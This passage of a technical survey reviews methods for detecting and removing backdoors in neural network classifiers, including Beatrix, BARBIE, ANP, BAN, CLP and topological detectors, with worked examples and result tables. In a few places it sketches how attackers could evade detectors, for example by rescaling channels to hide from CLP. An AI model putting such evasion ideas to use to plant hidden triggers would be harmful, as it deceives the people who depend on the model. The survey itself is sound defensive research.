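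According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), every detector must assume something about the data or the attack, because finding poisoned examples is otherwise an ill-defined problem. Assuming latent separability is useful against many kinds of attack, but an attacker who knows the defender relies on it can design an attack that avoids it. Abbasi and colleagues consider activation and spectral filters effective against many patch triggers with wrong labels, but say that standard data-cleaning methods work poorly when the trigger differs between images.

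### Correlations within a representation

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) address triggers that differ between images. They argue that with such triggers, the average representations of clean and triggered inputs can be too similar to tell apart, and that some earlier methods wrongly assume representations follow a normal distribution. In their tests, about 60 percent of the features did not follow one. Their detector, Beatrix, checks incoming inputs and needs the network's weights and a small set of clean examples, but no training data.

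Beatrix examines how features occur together. For each pair of channels, it multiplies the two activations at each position and adds up the products. The results form a table called a Gram matrix. Suppose a clean image gives two channels the activations (2, 0) and (2, 0), while a triggered image gives them (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each channel averages 1 in both images, so a method based on averages cannot tell the images apart. The Gram matrix entry for the pair is 4 in the clean image, where both channels respond at the same position, and 0 in the triggered image, where they respond at different positions.

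The method also uses higher-order versions of the matrix. At order p, it raises each activation to the power p before multiplying, then takes the p-th root of the sum of the products. This gives more weight to the strongest responses. If the products at four positions are 1, 1, 1 and 1 for one image and 4, 0, 0 and 0 for another, the matrix entry at order one is 4 for both images. At order two, it is 2 for the first image and 4 for the second.

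From the clean examples, Beatrix learns which values are normal for each class. It then flags an input whose values deviate too far from those of the class the network assigns it to. Against triggers that vary between images, its F1 score was 91.1 percent, compared with 36.9 percent for the best earlier method. (F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that really carry a trigger with the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags.)

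Beatrix only partly answers Qi and colleagues, because it was designed for varying triggers, not for attacks that deliberately remove the separation. It no longer needs two distant groups, but triggered inputs must still leave some unusual pattern in the activations, so an attacker who could match the correlations as well as the averages would defeat it. Some later detectors look for that pattern in more places. *TED++* (2025) describes an earlier method, TED, as more robust because it follows an input's representation through the layers instead of measuring distances at only a few.

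### A test for whole networks

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses representations for model-level detection and is designed to withstand attacks like those of Qi and colleagues. Its detector mixes two representations and checks which one determines the output, instead of measuring how far apart they are.

Let h be the part of the network after a middle layer, and let v_b and v_k be representations that h assigns to labels b and k. The relative competition score is the smallest β between 0 and 1 for which

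h((1 − β) · v_b + β · v_k) = k

A high score means that v_b dominates, because only a large share of v_k changes the output. In a hypothetical example, the logits of "stop" and "speed limit" equal the two values in the representation. If "stop" is (1, 0) and "speed limit" is (0, 1), the output changes once β passes 0.5. If an attacker has made "stop" the target label and training has strengthened its representation to (3, 0), the output changes only when β exceeds 3(1 − β), so β must pass 0.75.

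Zhang and colleagues first calculated these scores from real images, using triggered ones for the target label. In a clean CIFAR-10 network, the average scores they highlight were 0.52 and 0.44. In an infected network whose trigger worked on every class, the target label averaged 0.65. Other trojans lowered the score, to 0.32 for the source class when the trigger worked only on that class, to 0.17 for the target label when the trigger varied between images, and to 0.35 in one of Qi and colleagues' attacks. The detector therefore has to look for both unusually high and unusually low scores.

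A defender who has no images must construct the representations. For each label k, BARBIE searches for two. The ordinary representation minimises the loss ℓ(k, h(v)) for failing to output k, much as in FreeEagle. The isolated representation minimises

ℓ(k, h(v)) − (α / (m − 1)) · Σ ℓ(k′, h(v))

where the sum covers all the other labels k′, m is the number of labels, and α is usually 0.5. Subtracting the other labels' losses also drives their probabilities down. In an infected network, the ordinary representation of the target label mixes normal features with those of the trojan, and Zhang and colleagues expect the isolated one to contain more of the trojan's.

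BARBIE then measures how much of each label's ordinary representation is needed to override every other label's isolated one. It compares the individual scores, their averages for each label, and statistics such as their spread and skewness with the ranges found in clean networks. Zhang and colleagues widen these ranges because 16 to 22 percent of clean networks would otherwise fall outside them and be falsely flagged.

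The paper describes a defender who has only the suspect network, but the main experiments set those ranges with 60 clean networks of the same design, trained on the same data set. This requirement is less demanding than having infected examples, but still considerable. When the clean networks were trained on a different but related data set, average detection fell to between 79 and 95 percent, depending on the pair of data sets. When 5 or 10 percent of the supposedly clean networks were infected, detection remained at 77 percent or higher for every attack.

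The table compares BARBIE with two earlier detectors. Each entry gives the lowest and highest percentage of infected networks detected across four data sets: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and ten ImageNet classes. Each combination of attack and data set had 200 infected networks.

| Attack | ABS | FreeEagle | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, any class | 20–99 | 90–100 | 100 |
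| Patch, one source class | 5–65 | 66–74 | 93–100 |
| Different trigger for each image | 7–98 | 18–98 | 100 |
| Qi and colleagues, patch version | 95–98 | 60–97 | 100 |
| Qi and colleagues, blended version | 35–95 | 24–94 | 100 |

BARBIE raised false alarms on 0.3 to 3.7 percent of clean networks. The other detectors had an advantage over it in this comparison because their thresholds were set with infected as well as clean networks. ABS's results against the patch version show that an attack that hides poisoned examples from clustering can still be detected by stimulating single neurons.

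Beatrix did poorly in the same experiments, but it was not designed for model-level detection, so these results are weak evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues adapted it by treating an unusually high or low alarm threshold as a sign of infection. The low-threshold version detected at least 89 percent of the CIFAR-10 networks with triggers that worked on any class, but none on the other three data sets.

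BARBIE's own figures also warrant some caution, because Zhang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each data set. Reducing one of them, α, from 0.5 to 0 lowered average detection on CIFAR-10 from 97 to 41 percent. A defender who has no infected networks cannot measure a detection rate to check the chosen settings.

They also designed attacks against BARBIE. One added a training penalty that pulled the representations of triggered images towards those of clean images from the target class. BARBIE still detected at least 99.7 percent of the resulting networks. If the penalty had made the representations identical, the later layers would have needed no special response to the trigger, and BARBIE should have found little. Either some difference survived, or BARBIE recognises other side effects of the attacker's training. In the second case, it might perform less well against an attacker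 whose training procedure more closely resembles that of the clean reference networks.

There is still little independent evidence of how well BARBIE works. Yu and colleagues tested detectors on more than 5,000 infected networks covering 12 designs and 20 kinds of trigger. They report that earlier detectors that need no data found at most about 64 percent of the infected networks, while their own, which examines only the weights of the final layer, found 97 percent. The 64 percent is an upper figure for a group of methods rather than BARBIE's own score, and the benchmark comes from the developers of a competing detector. They also criticize BARBIE specifically for being slow. It compares every pair of labels, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of labels, and they put its running time at more than five hours for a network with 200 labels.

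## Do sensitivity, statistics or connections mark out trojan-related neurons?

A defender who wants to remove a trojan has to know which neurons to change, and comparisons of whole representations, such as BARBIE's, do not identify them. *Fine-Pruning* chose the channels that were least active on clean images, but a channel may also be inactive because it is unused or because it responds to a rare class. Later researchers looked for more specific signs that a defender could measure without the trigger. They examined how easily small changes to a neuron bring out the target label, how strongly a channel can react to its input, how its activations are distributed, and which distant neurons it is linked to.

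### Provoking the trojan through the weights

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, provoke a trojan by changing a network's weights instead of its input. They multiply each neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with a different δ and ξ for every neuron. A limit ε keeps the changes small. With ε = 0.4, for example, no weight or bias changes by more than 40 percent. Gradient steps then look for the changes that do the most damage on clean images:

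max ℓ((1 + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and ℓ is the loss for failing to output the correct labels.

Suppose a trojan-related neuron receives a weighted sum of 0.9 from a clean image and has a bias of −1. The total is −0.1, so the neuron outputs zero. With ε = 0.4, the search can raise the sum to 1.26 and shrink the bias to −0.6. The neuron now outputs 0.66, although the image has no trigger. If later layers map this neuron's activity to the target label, the clean image may receive that label.

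Wu and Wang tried this on three CIFAR-10 networks: a clean one, one with a fixed trigger, and one with a different trigger for each image. Under the same limit, the infected networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of those errors were predictions of the target label. The clean network also favoured one wrong label, but much less strongly.

Their repair method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), looks for neurons whose removal makes the network resistant to such changes. It gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1, which scales the neuron's incoming weights, and minimises

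α · ℓ(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max ℓ((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second lowers the loss under the most damaging changes. With α = 0.2, the second term counts four times as much as the first. The program alternates between the two searches, taking one step to find damaging changes and one step to adjust the masks. At the end it deletes every neuron whose mask value is below 0.2. (Many modern networks rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread, a step called batch normalisation, which can cancel changes to the weights and bias. In those networks ANP changes the scale and shift that follow this step.)

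ANP needs the network's weights and a few clean images, and it does not determine whether the network is infected. Wu and Wang used 500 images, 1 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set. So few can be enough because the search sets values for neurons, not for individual weights, and the ResNet-18 they tested has only 4,810 neurons by their count, compared with about 11 million weights. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

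| Attack | Attack success before | After Fine-Pruning | After ANP | Clean accuracy before | After ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 93.7 | 90.2 |
| Blended pattern | 100.0 | 65.4 | 0.5 | 94.8 | 93.4 |
| Different trigger for each image, one target | 98.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 93.9 | 92.6 |
| Different trigger for each image, several targets | 92.9 | 32.4 | 0.9 | 94.1 | 92.8 |
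| Clean-label attack | 99.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 93.8 | 92.7 |
| Clean-label attack, wave pattern | 94.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Selecting neurons by sensitivity worked better than selecting them by quietness on four of the six attacks, and about equally well on the other two. ANP can also prune any layer, while Fine-Pruning prunes only the last convolutional one. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In a small digit classifier, Wu and Wang reduced attack success to 0.43 percent by deleting two neurons in the second layer, whereas deleting 150 in the fully connected layer left attack success at 4.42 percent and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48 percent.

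But sensitive neurons are not always trojan-related. Wu and Wang varied how thoroughly the program searched for damaging changes to a network infected with a blended trigger.

| Search steps | ε = 0.1: neurons pruned | Attack success (%) | ε = 0.4: neurons pruned | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.2 | 233 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 188 | 13.4 | 239 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 235 | 1.1 | 281 | 5.3 |
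| 10 | 259 | 0.9 | 296 | 31.3 |

When only small changes were allowed, a longer search helped ANP find more of the trojan, but with large changes it removed more neurons and left more of the trojan in place. Wu and Wang explain that many neurons become sensitive under large changes, so the method can no longer identify the ones that matter. ANP works between these extremes, but a defender who has no triggered images cannot find the right settings by measuring attack success. Wu and Wang suggest choosing settings on a known attack and reusing them, and report that a wide range of settings works.

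Two groups with competing methods obtained less consistent results. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, ran ANP with its default settings on five CIFAR-10 attacks. Attack success fell below 5 percent for three and was 13.8 percent for a trigger that slightly warps the image. For a blended trigger, it was still 97.2 percent, although Wu and Wang had reduced it to 0.5 percent with the same network design and a similar trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, tuned ANP's settings and reduced a blended attack's success to 5 percent. But attack success was still 86.2 percent for a patch that shifts every class to the next one, and 87 percent for warping on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Three of their seven CIFAR-10 results for ANP are identical to those of another method in the same table, probably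 because of a copying error, and are best ignored. The different results for blended triggers suggest the useful range of settings depends on how the attacker trained the network.

### From neuron noise to a detector

If damaging changes to the weights push an infected network towards one label, a defender can use them to test for infection. Xu and colleagues do this in BAN, a model-level detector that needs the network's weights and a set of clean images 1 percent the size of the training set. Like ANP, it first searches for damaging changes, which Xu and colleagues call neuron noise. Repeated searches on the same network gave quite different results, so they added a second step to strengthen the effect.

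The second step divides the features in the last hidden layer into two parts. If g is the network up to that layer, h is the final classification layer, and y is an image's correct label, BAN searches for a mask m that minimises

ℓ(h(m · g(x)), y) − ℓ(h((1 − m) · g(x)), y) + λ · |m|

The first term requires the features inside the mask to give the correct label, the second rewards wrong answers from the features outside it, and the third keeps the mask small. The features outside a small mask usually still support the correct label in a clean network, but Xu and colleagues expect the trojan's features to remain there in an infected one.

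BAN then adds the noise to the weights, keeps only the features outside the mask, and classifies the clean images again. If the network gives many of them the same wrong label, BAN reports a trojan. BAN examines the labels only at the end, so it needs one search for the whole network instead of one per label.

BTI-DBF, an earlier detector that separates features in a similar way, lacks the size penalty λ, so its mask can grow until it includes nearly every feature and leaves nothing to examine. In tests on ResNet-18, it detected 5 of 20 networks with a patch trigger and none of 20 with a blended one. After Xu and colleagues added the penalty, it detected 18 of the networks with a patch trigger and all 20 with a blended one.

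The main test used CIFAR-10 and three network designs. It included 20 infected networks for each combination of design and attack and 20 clean networks of each design, for a total of 300 infected and 60 clean networks. The table adds up the results for the three designs.

| Networks (60 of each kind) | Flagged by Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF with the penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 56 | 46 | 53 | 59 |
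| Blended pattern | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 |
| Slight warping | 34 | 47 | 48 | 59 |
| Different trigger for each image | 0 | 37 | 54 | 59 |
| Reduced colours | 9 | 33 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 |

*BAN* reports in its abstract that its detection success rate is on average 9.99% higher than BTI-DBF's. In its main results, the averages are 97.22% for BAN and 86.39% for the improved version of BTI-DBF, a difference of 10.83 points. FeatureRE performs much worse in *BAN* than in its own paper. Xu and colleagues found that its default settings failed even on simple patches, and they had to loosen its limits on the mask and the trigger.

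Neural Cleanse, the oldest detector in the table, did best on blended patterns and better than FeatureRE on patches. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the trojan's features in the last hidden layer. They measured the loss from the features outside the mask, which is high when those features give wrong labels. It was 2.34 for a warping trigger but only 0.26 for a patch, so a detector that looks for a strong, separate group of features can miss the simpler patch attack.

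Their measurements also support a suggestion by Qiu and colleagues that light poisoning makes a trojan less distinct in the hidden layers. For a patch trigger, the loss outside the mask was 0.17 with 1 percent of the data poisoned, 2.06 with 10 percent, and 4.27 with 50 percent. All the patch networks in BAN's main test had 5 percent of their data poisoned. Xu and colleagues tested other levels only for repair, so these experiments do not show whether BAN would detect a trojan planted by poisoning 1 percent of the data.

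BAN also did well on other attacks and data sets. It judged all 60 networks correctly on Tiny ImageNet and a 200-class version of ImageNet, and detected 18 of 20 networks with a clean-label trojan. Xu and colleagues also report that it resists two attacks that hide the difference between clean and triggered representations, one of them from Qi and colleagues. However, BAN looks sensitive to the setting λ. In their CIFAR-10 example, the mask covered 7,898 of 8,192 features when λ was 0.7 and the equivalent of 597 when λ was 0.8. BAN uses 0.75, and a defender with a different kind of network would have to find a suitable value again.

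Xu and colleagues use the same noise to repair a network. They fine-tune the weights on clean images equal to 5 percent of the training set, so that the network gives correct labels both with and without the noise. Across five CIFAR-10 attacks, this reduced average attack success from 99.3 to 2.2 percent, while accuracy on clean images fell from 93.8 to 92.4 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 38.8 percent. The repair was less complete in Swin, a transformer-based image classifier, where a blended trigger still worked 26.2 percent of the time.

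### Channels with a large possible response

ANP measures how much the output depends on a neuron, whereas Zheng, Tang and colleagues measure how much a channel can change when the input changes. A small trigger has to produce a large effect somewhere in the network, so they expect the channels that recognise it to be unusually sensitive to changes in the image.

To test this, they first need to know which channels the trigger affects. They define trigger-activated change (TAC) as the average difference that the trigger makes to a channel's activations:

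TAC(k) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ‖aₖ(xᵢ) − aₖ(x′ᵢ)‖

Here aₖ(x) is the list of activations of channel k for image x, x′ᵢ is image xᵢ with the trigger added, and N is the number of images. If a channel with two positions has activations (1, 0) without the trigger and (4, 4) with it, the difference is (3, 4), whose length is 5. TAC requires the real trigger, so a defender cannot calculate it. Researchers can use it to check whether a measure that a defender can calculate picks out the same channels. TAC measures how strongly a channel responds to the trigger, but it doesn't measure how much the channel influences the output.

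The proposed measure is the channel's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of a change in the channel's output to the change in input that produced it. For a single neuron with weights 3 and 4, an input change of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and changes the weighted sum by 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. No change of that length has a larger effect, so the constant is 5.

For a channel deep in a network, the exact constant is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper limit. This limit is the largest factor by which the channel's own weights can enlarge a change, multiplied by the corresponding factors for all earlier layers. ReLU never enlarges a change, so it doesn't raise the limit. All channels in a layer share the same earlier layers, so a defender can compare them by their own weights alone. Runkai Zheng and colleagues plotted this limit against TAC for a network with a patch trigger and found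 a strong correlation. Most of the channels with exceptionally high TAC also had exceptionally high limits.

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) deletes every channel whose value is more than u standard deviations above the average for its layer. Suppose a layer has 20 channels, 19 with a value of 1 and one with a value of 5. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.87. With u = 3, the threshold is 1.2 + 3 × 0.87, or about 3.8, so CLP deletes the channel with a value of 5 and keeps the others.

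This rule can fail when a trojan uses several channels. If two of the 20 channels have a value of 5, the mean rises to 1.4 and the standard deviation to 1.2, so the threshold is exactly 5. Neither channel exceeds it, so CLP deletes nothing. The same happens in any layer where at least a tenth of the channels share one high value and the rest share a lower one. The median-based test in Neural Cleanse is less prone to this problem.

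CLP repairs networks without using any images. Runkai Zheng and colleagues tested it on ResNet-18 networks with seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet. Average attack success fell from 98.7 to 2.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 97.5 to 1.9 percent on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by 0.67 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 points on Tiny ImageNet. The most resistant attack, which used a different trigger for each image, succeeded 9.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.7 percent on Tiny ImageNet after the repair. CLP took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 22 seconds for ANP on a graphics card.

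These results are good evidence that the deleted channels help to cause the trojan's behaviour. CLP lowered attack success far more than clean accuracy, and there was no later fine-tuning that could have removed the trojan. But the result depends on u, which was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. The best value for the VGG-16 design was about 9, though Runkai Zheng and colleagues report that values between 3 and 4 generally work well across designs. The choice of u had the least room for error with a clean-label attack, perhaps because the trojan's channels had less extreme weights there. A defender without images cannot check whether the chosen u has damaged normal accuracy.

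An attacker who controls the weights could probably hide a channel from CLP by rescaling it. Rescaling also changes the pattern sizes in Tang and colleagues' method. In the first example, rescaling by a factor of ten lowers the channel's value from 5 to 0.5, below all the normal ones, without changing the network's output. The larger outgoing weights raise values in the next layer, but if all the channels there rely on this one to a similar extent, none will stand out. None of the seven attacks in the CIFAR-10 tests rescales channels this way.

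### Distributions with and without the trigger

CLP predicts from the weights how much a channel's activation could change. Other researchers compare the activations that clean and triggered images produce. *Preactivation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons*, the 2022 paper cited earlier on the effects of pruning, examines the pre-activation, which is a neuron's weighted sum plus its bias before ReLU. Clean and triggered images give a trojan-related neuron clearly different distributions of pre-activations. The pre-activation can contain more information than the activation because ReLU turns both −5 and −0.1 into zero, even though −0.1 is much closer to activating the neuron.

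*UNIT* (2024), which describes a repair method, reports a similar pattern in activations. It compares 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered CIFAR-10 images in ResNet-18 networks, using only neurons selected as responsible for the trojan. The triggered images produced much higher activations than the clean ones in infected networks, but the two sets were indistinguishable in a clean network. According to *UNIT*, attacks designed to remove the separation between clean and triggered representations still leave the two separated in these individual neurons.

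*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) finds that the shift in a hidden layer's activations also has a consistent direction across different images with the same trigger. The trigger causes almost no shift in a clean classifier. The paper proposes repairing the infected classifier by aligning the distribution of triggered activations with the clean one.

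This pattern helps to explain why trojans leave traces in the hidden layers, but it is only indirectly useful for inspecting a network, because both comparisons require triggered images. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is near 0 for clean images and near 10 for triggered ones. A defender with poisoned training data could see a small second group of values near 10, but one with only clean images would see just the group near 0 and have no reason to suspect the neuron. A defender without triggered images therefore has to reconstruct the trigger or find another sign that is visible on clean images.

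### Shortcuts between early and late layers

Links between neurons might help identify the trojan-related ones. A trigger is often a small local pattern that early layers can detect, and an infected network's output depends on whether they detect it. In *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) therefore look for neurons in early and late layers whose activations rise and fall together, even when no weight connects them directly.

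Some researchers run many inputs through a network, record every neuron's activation, and calculate the correlation ρ between each pair of neurons. They treat 1 − ρ as the distance between two neurons, so neurons that respond similarly are close together. They describe the resulting structure with persistent homology, a mathematical method that gradually raises a distance threshold, links every pair of neurons within it, and records when groups and loops appear and disappear.

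Suppose four neurons, A, B, C and D, are in successive layers. The pairs A–B, B–C, C–D and D–A have correlations of 0.6, while A–C and B–D have correlations of 0.3. The corresponding distances are 0.4 and 0.7. Below a threshold of 0.4, no neurons are linked. At 0.4, four links join them into a single group and form a loop. At 0.7, the links A–C and B–D divide the loop into triangles, which fill it in. The loop lasts from 0.4 to 0.7, so its persistence is 0.3. The D–A link is a shortcut because it connects the last layer to the first.

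Songzhu Zheng and colleagues compared 70 clean and 70 infected digit classifiers, using a mixture of clean and triggered images. In the infected networks, groups of neurons merged at lower thresholds on average because their activations were more strongly correlated. The longest-lasting loop also persisted for longer, and both differences were significant at the 99 percent level. This loop often included a link between an early and a late layer, which clean networks hardly ever had. But several loops can describe the same gap in the structure, and the algorithm selects one of them, so the neurons in the reported loop are not necessarily the ones that carry the trojan.

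The comparison used triggered images, which a defender does not have. For their detector, Songzhu Zheng and colleagues take a few clean images and change one pixel or small patch at a time to produce enough inputs. The clean and infected networks still differed significantly with these inputs. The detector calculates 12 measurements from the loops and groups and passes them to a small neural network, trained to recognise infection using networks already labelled clean or infected. This requires far more preparation than BAN, because someone has to train or collect the labelled networks first.

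| Task and network | Correct verdicts (%) | Chance that an infected network scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 85 | 0.89 |
| Handwritten digits, ResNet-18 | 87 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | 84 | 0.93 |
| TrojAI round 1, ResNet-50 | 77 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 1, DenseNet-121 | 62 | 0.69 |

The loops and groups improved detection beyond what the correlations alone achieved. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the topological detector scored 0.97 in the last column, compared with 0.81 for a classifier that received the correlations directly. DF-TND, the activation-maximisation detector, scored 0.45 and 0.51 on the two TrojAI sets, no better than guessing.

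The topological detector did much worse on TrojAI's DenseNet networks. DenseNet connects each layer directly to many later ones, so even a clean network might have strong correlations between distant layers. This cannot fully explain the result, because the detector worked well on DenseNet networks trained on CIFAR-10. The trojans also differed. Songzhu Zheng and colleagues trained their networks with a fixed-shape trigger that worked on one source class, while TrojAI used random polygons that worked on all classes.

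They also prove that a pair of small networks exists, one clean and one infected, whose structures differ greatly. The proof uses artificial data and networks with two hidden layers of four neurons. It shows that a trojan can change the structure in this way, but not that trojans usually do.

### Neurons that support the wrong label

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, look for the last part of the shortcut, where hidden neurons raise the target label's logit. An attribution measures how much a neuron contributed to a particular label. It is counterfactual when the network did not choose that label. For a clean image of a stop sign, for example, the method identifies the neurons that contributed most to "speed limit".

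In the simplest case, a neuron's contribution to a label's logit is its activation times its weight to that label. Suppose the second-to-last layer has three neurons, and a clean image of a stop sign produces these values.

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to "speed limit" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

Neuron 3 is the least active but contributes most to the label. If this happens on many clean images, Sikka and colleagues call the neuron a ghost neuron and suspect that it represents the trigger. Their detector increases the activations of each label's ghost neurons step by step and measures the network's accuracy at each step. Accuracy should fall quickly in an infected network once these neurons are active enough to imitate the trigger, and more gradually in a clean one. A second neural network, designed so that the number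 and order of the labels do not matter, uses the accuracy curves to classify the network as infected or clean.

The method stimulates neurons much as ABS does, but first uses clean images to choose which neurons to stimulate for each label. It can select several neurons, so it does not rely on one neuron being sufficient by itself. Sikka and colleagues report that the neurons are active on ordinary images of the target class as well as on triggered images, contrary to the dormancy account in *Fine-Pruning*.

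They argue mathematically that the trojan should concentrate in a few neurons of this layer. If the attacker trains the trigger to work even after small changes, as a trigger in the physical world must, training shrinks weights too weak to survive those changes and leaves the strong ones. The argument covers only the final layer and two labels, so it gives a reason to expect concentration but does not guarantee it.

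The detector identifies infected networks but does not repair them. It needs the network's weights, a few clean labelled images, and other networks to train the part that classifies a network as infected or clean. Sikka and colleagues tested it on more than 1,000 networks, including TrojAI networks with polygon and photo-filter triggers, and report a 10 percent improvement over the best existing methods.

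A search without the trigger can sometimes find the neurons that the trigger uses. *CatchBackdoor* (2021) describes a detector that follows important paths through a network and generates inputs to activate them. In four infected networks, the generated inputs and real triggered inputs shared more than half of their ten most active neurons in the second-to-last layer.

### Active paths in an intrusion detector

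If a defender has data that contain the trigger, the paths can also show which part of the input the trigger occupies. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a network that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious. Each input describes one connection with 121 numbers.

In a ReLU network, neurons that output zero have no influence on the result for that input. The remaining connections from the input to the output are the active paths, and together they reduce the network to a simple weighted sum. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

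output = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 3 · max(0, x₂ − 5)

For the input (3, 1), only the first neuron is active. The output is 2x₁ − 2x₂ = 4, to which the second input contributes −2. For (3, 8), only the second neuron is active. The output is 3x₂ − 15 = 9, to which the second input contributes 24. If 8 were the trigger value, this large contribution would reveal it.

Høyheim and colleagues calculate the contribution of every number in every record, group records with similar contributions, and compare each group with the largest one. An analyst then examines the features that differ most. To repair the network without retraining, the method finds paths often used by triggered records and deletes the weights leading from the suspect feature into those paths.

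They tested the method on about 1.9 million records of simulated traffic and planted a trojan by poisoning 1 percent of the data. The trigger was an unusual value of the packets' time to live, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. Its maximum was normally between 62 and 64, but the attacker set it to 66. In a second experiment, the attacker also set the minimum to 61. The table shows the percentage of malicious records that the network recognised.

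| Trigger | Before repair: no trigger | Before repair: with trigger | After repair: no trigger | After repair: with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.3 | 5.2 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Two features | 90.9 | 0.0 | 90.9 | 90.5 |

The grouping also worked well. With one feature, all 3,233 records in the smaller group had the value 66, and only three records in the larger group did. With two features, the groups were less distinct and each feature contributed less, which suggests that a trigger spread over many features would be harder to find.

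The repair is convincing on these two networks, but the detection test was easy. The value 66 never occurred in the original data, so an analyst could have noticed it by listing each feature's values, without examining the network. A trigger made from an unusual combination of common values would be a better test. Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that they planted both trojans themselves, used a single data set, and did not compare their method with others. They add that their method cannot distinguish a trojan from an accidental reliance on one feature, so someone who knows what normal traffic looks like has to make that judgement.

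## Why do many detectors not examine hidden neurons?

In 2020, Tang and colleagues wrote that existing detectors "usually do not explore the information from hidden neurons". They cited *BadNets* and *Fine-Pruning* to show that infected networks contain trojan-related neurons, and concluded that the field needed a neuron-level detector like the one they then sketched. They did not say why other researchers had neglected hidden neurons.

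The references in Tang and colleagues' paper complicate their claim that many detectors do not examine hidden neurons. Their introduction lists six defences that can detect or reconstruct existing triggers, and three of these measure hidden activations: Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning. However, the first two screen training data and the third repairs networks, so none of them decides whether a downloaded network is infected. The other three, Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and NeuronInspect, do decide this, and their verdicts do not depend on measuring hidden neurons. The claim therefore fits the model-level detectors that Tang and colleagues cited, but they did not cite ABS, a model-level detector from the year before that stimulates hidden neurons one at a time.

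### Detectors up to 2020

STRIP checks incoming inputs using only the network's outputs, so the defender doesn't have to examine hidden neurons. As Reese and colleagues describe it, the method superimposes other images on the input and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is high when they are uncertain or varied. If a defender blends an ordinary stop sign with ten other pictures, the network will probably give several different labels. A trigger for "speed limit" should override the other features and produce that label nearly every time, so low entropy is suspicious.

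DeepInspect reconstructs triggers by training a second network to generate them, and TABOR does so by adding constraints to a search like the one in Neural Cleanse. NeuronInspect, despite its name, uses what its subtitle calls "output explanations". It computes a heatmap for each label, showing how strongly each pixel of a clean image affects that label's output. According to Tang and colleagues, it then measures how sparse, smooth and persistent the heatmap is, and looks for a label with unusual values. A trojan's target label should stand out because a few neighbouring pixels strongly affect it in every image.

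Two other detectors are designed to use only a network's outputs. Universal Litmus Patterns is a small set of artificial images, optimised so that clean and infected networks respond to them differently. Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) also optimises a set of queries, and trains a classifier on the outputs of many clean and infected networks that the defender has prepared. In both cases the defender sends the queries to a suspect network and classifies its outputs. Ten queries to a network with 43 labels give 430 numbers, regardless of the network's internal structure.

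| Detector | Task | What the defender needs | Use of hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Clustering (2018) | Screen training data | Poisoned training data and a network trained on it | Explicit |
| Spectral Signatures (2018) | Screen training data | Poisoned training data and a network trained on it | Explicit |
| Neural Cleanse (2019) | Judge a network | Weights, clean images | Implicit |
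| ABS (2019) | Judge a network | Weights, one clean image per label | Explicit |
| STRIP (2019) | Screen incoming inputs | Outputs, clean images | None |
| DeepInspect (2019) | Judge a network | The network, no clean images | None or implicit |
| TABOR (2019) | Judge a network | Weights, clean images | Implicit |
| NeuronInspect (2019) | Judge a network | Weights, clean images | Implicit |
| MNTD (2019) | Judge a network | Outputs, some clean data, many reference networks | None |
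| Universal Litmus Patterns (2020) | Judge a network | Outputs, many reference networks | None |
| DF-TND (2020) | Judge a network | Weights | Explicit |
| Counterfactual attributions (2020) | Judge a network | Weights, clean images, reference networks | Explicit |

DeepInspect is hard to classify because its developers call it a black-box method, but training a generator against a network normally requires gradients. The last two detectors appeared in the same year as Tang and colleagues' paper, so they are weak evidence of what was available when it was written. Of the other ten, three use hidden neurons explicitly. Seven of those ten judge whole networks, and of these seven only ABS uses hidden neurons explicitly.

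The list is a selection of well-known methods, so the proportions are rough. "Usually" was still a reasonable description of model-level detectors, but it was wrong for methods that screen training data, because the best known of these had relied on hidden activations since 2018.

### How a silent trojan escaped two detectors

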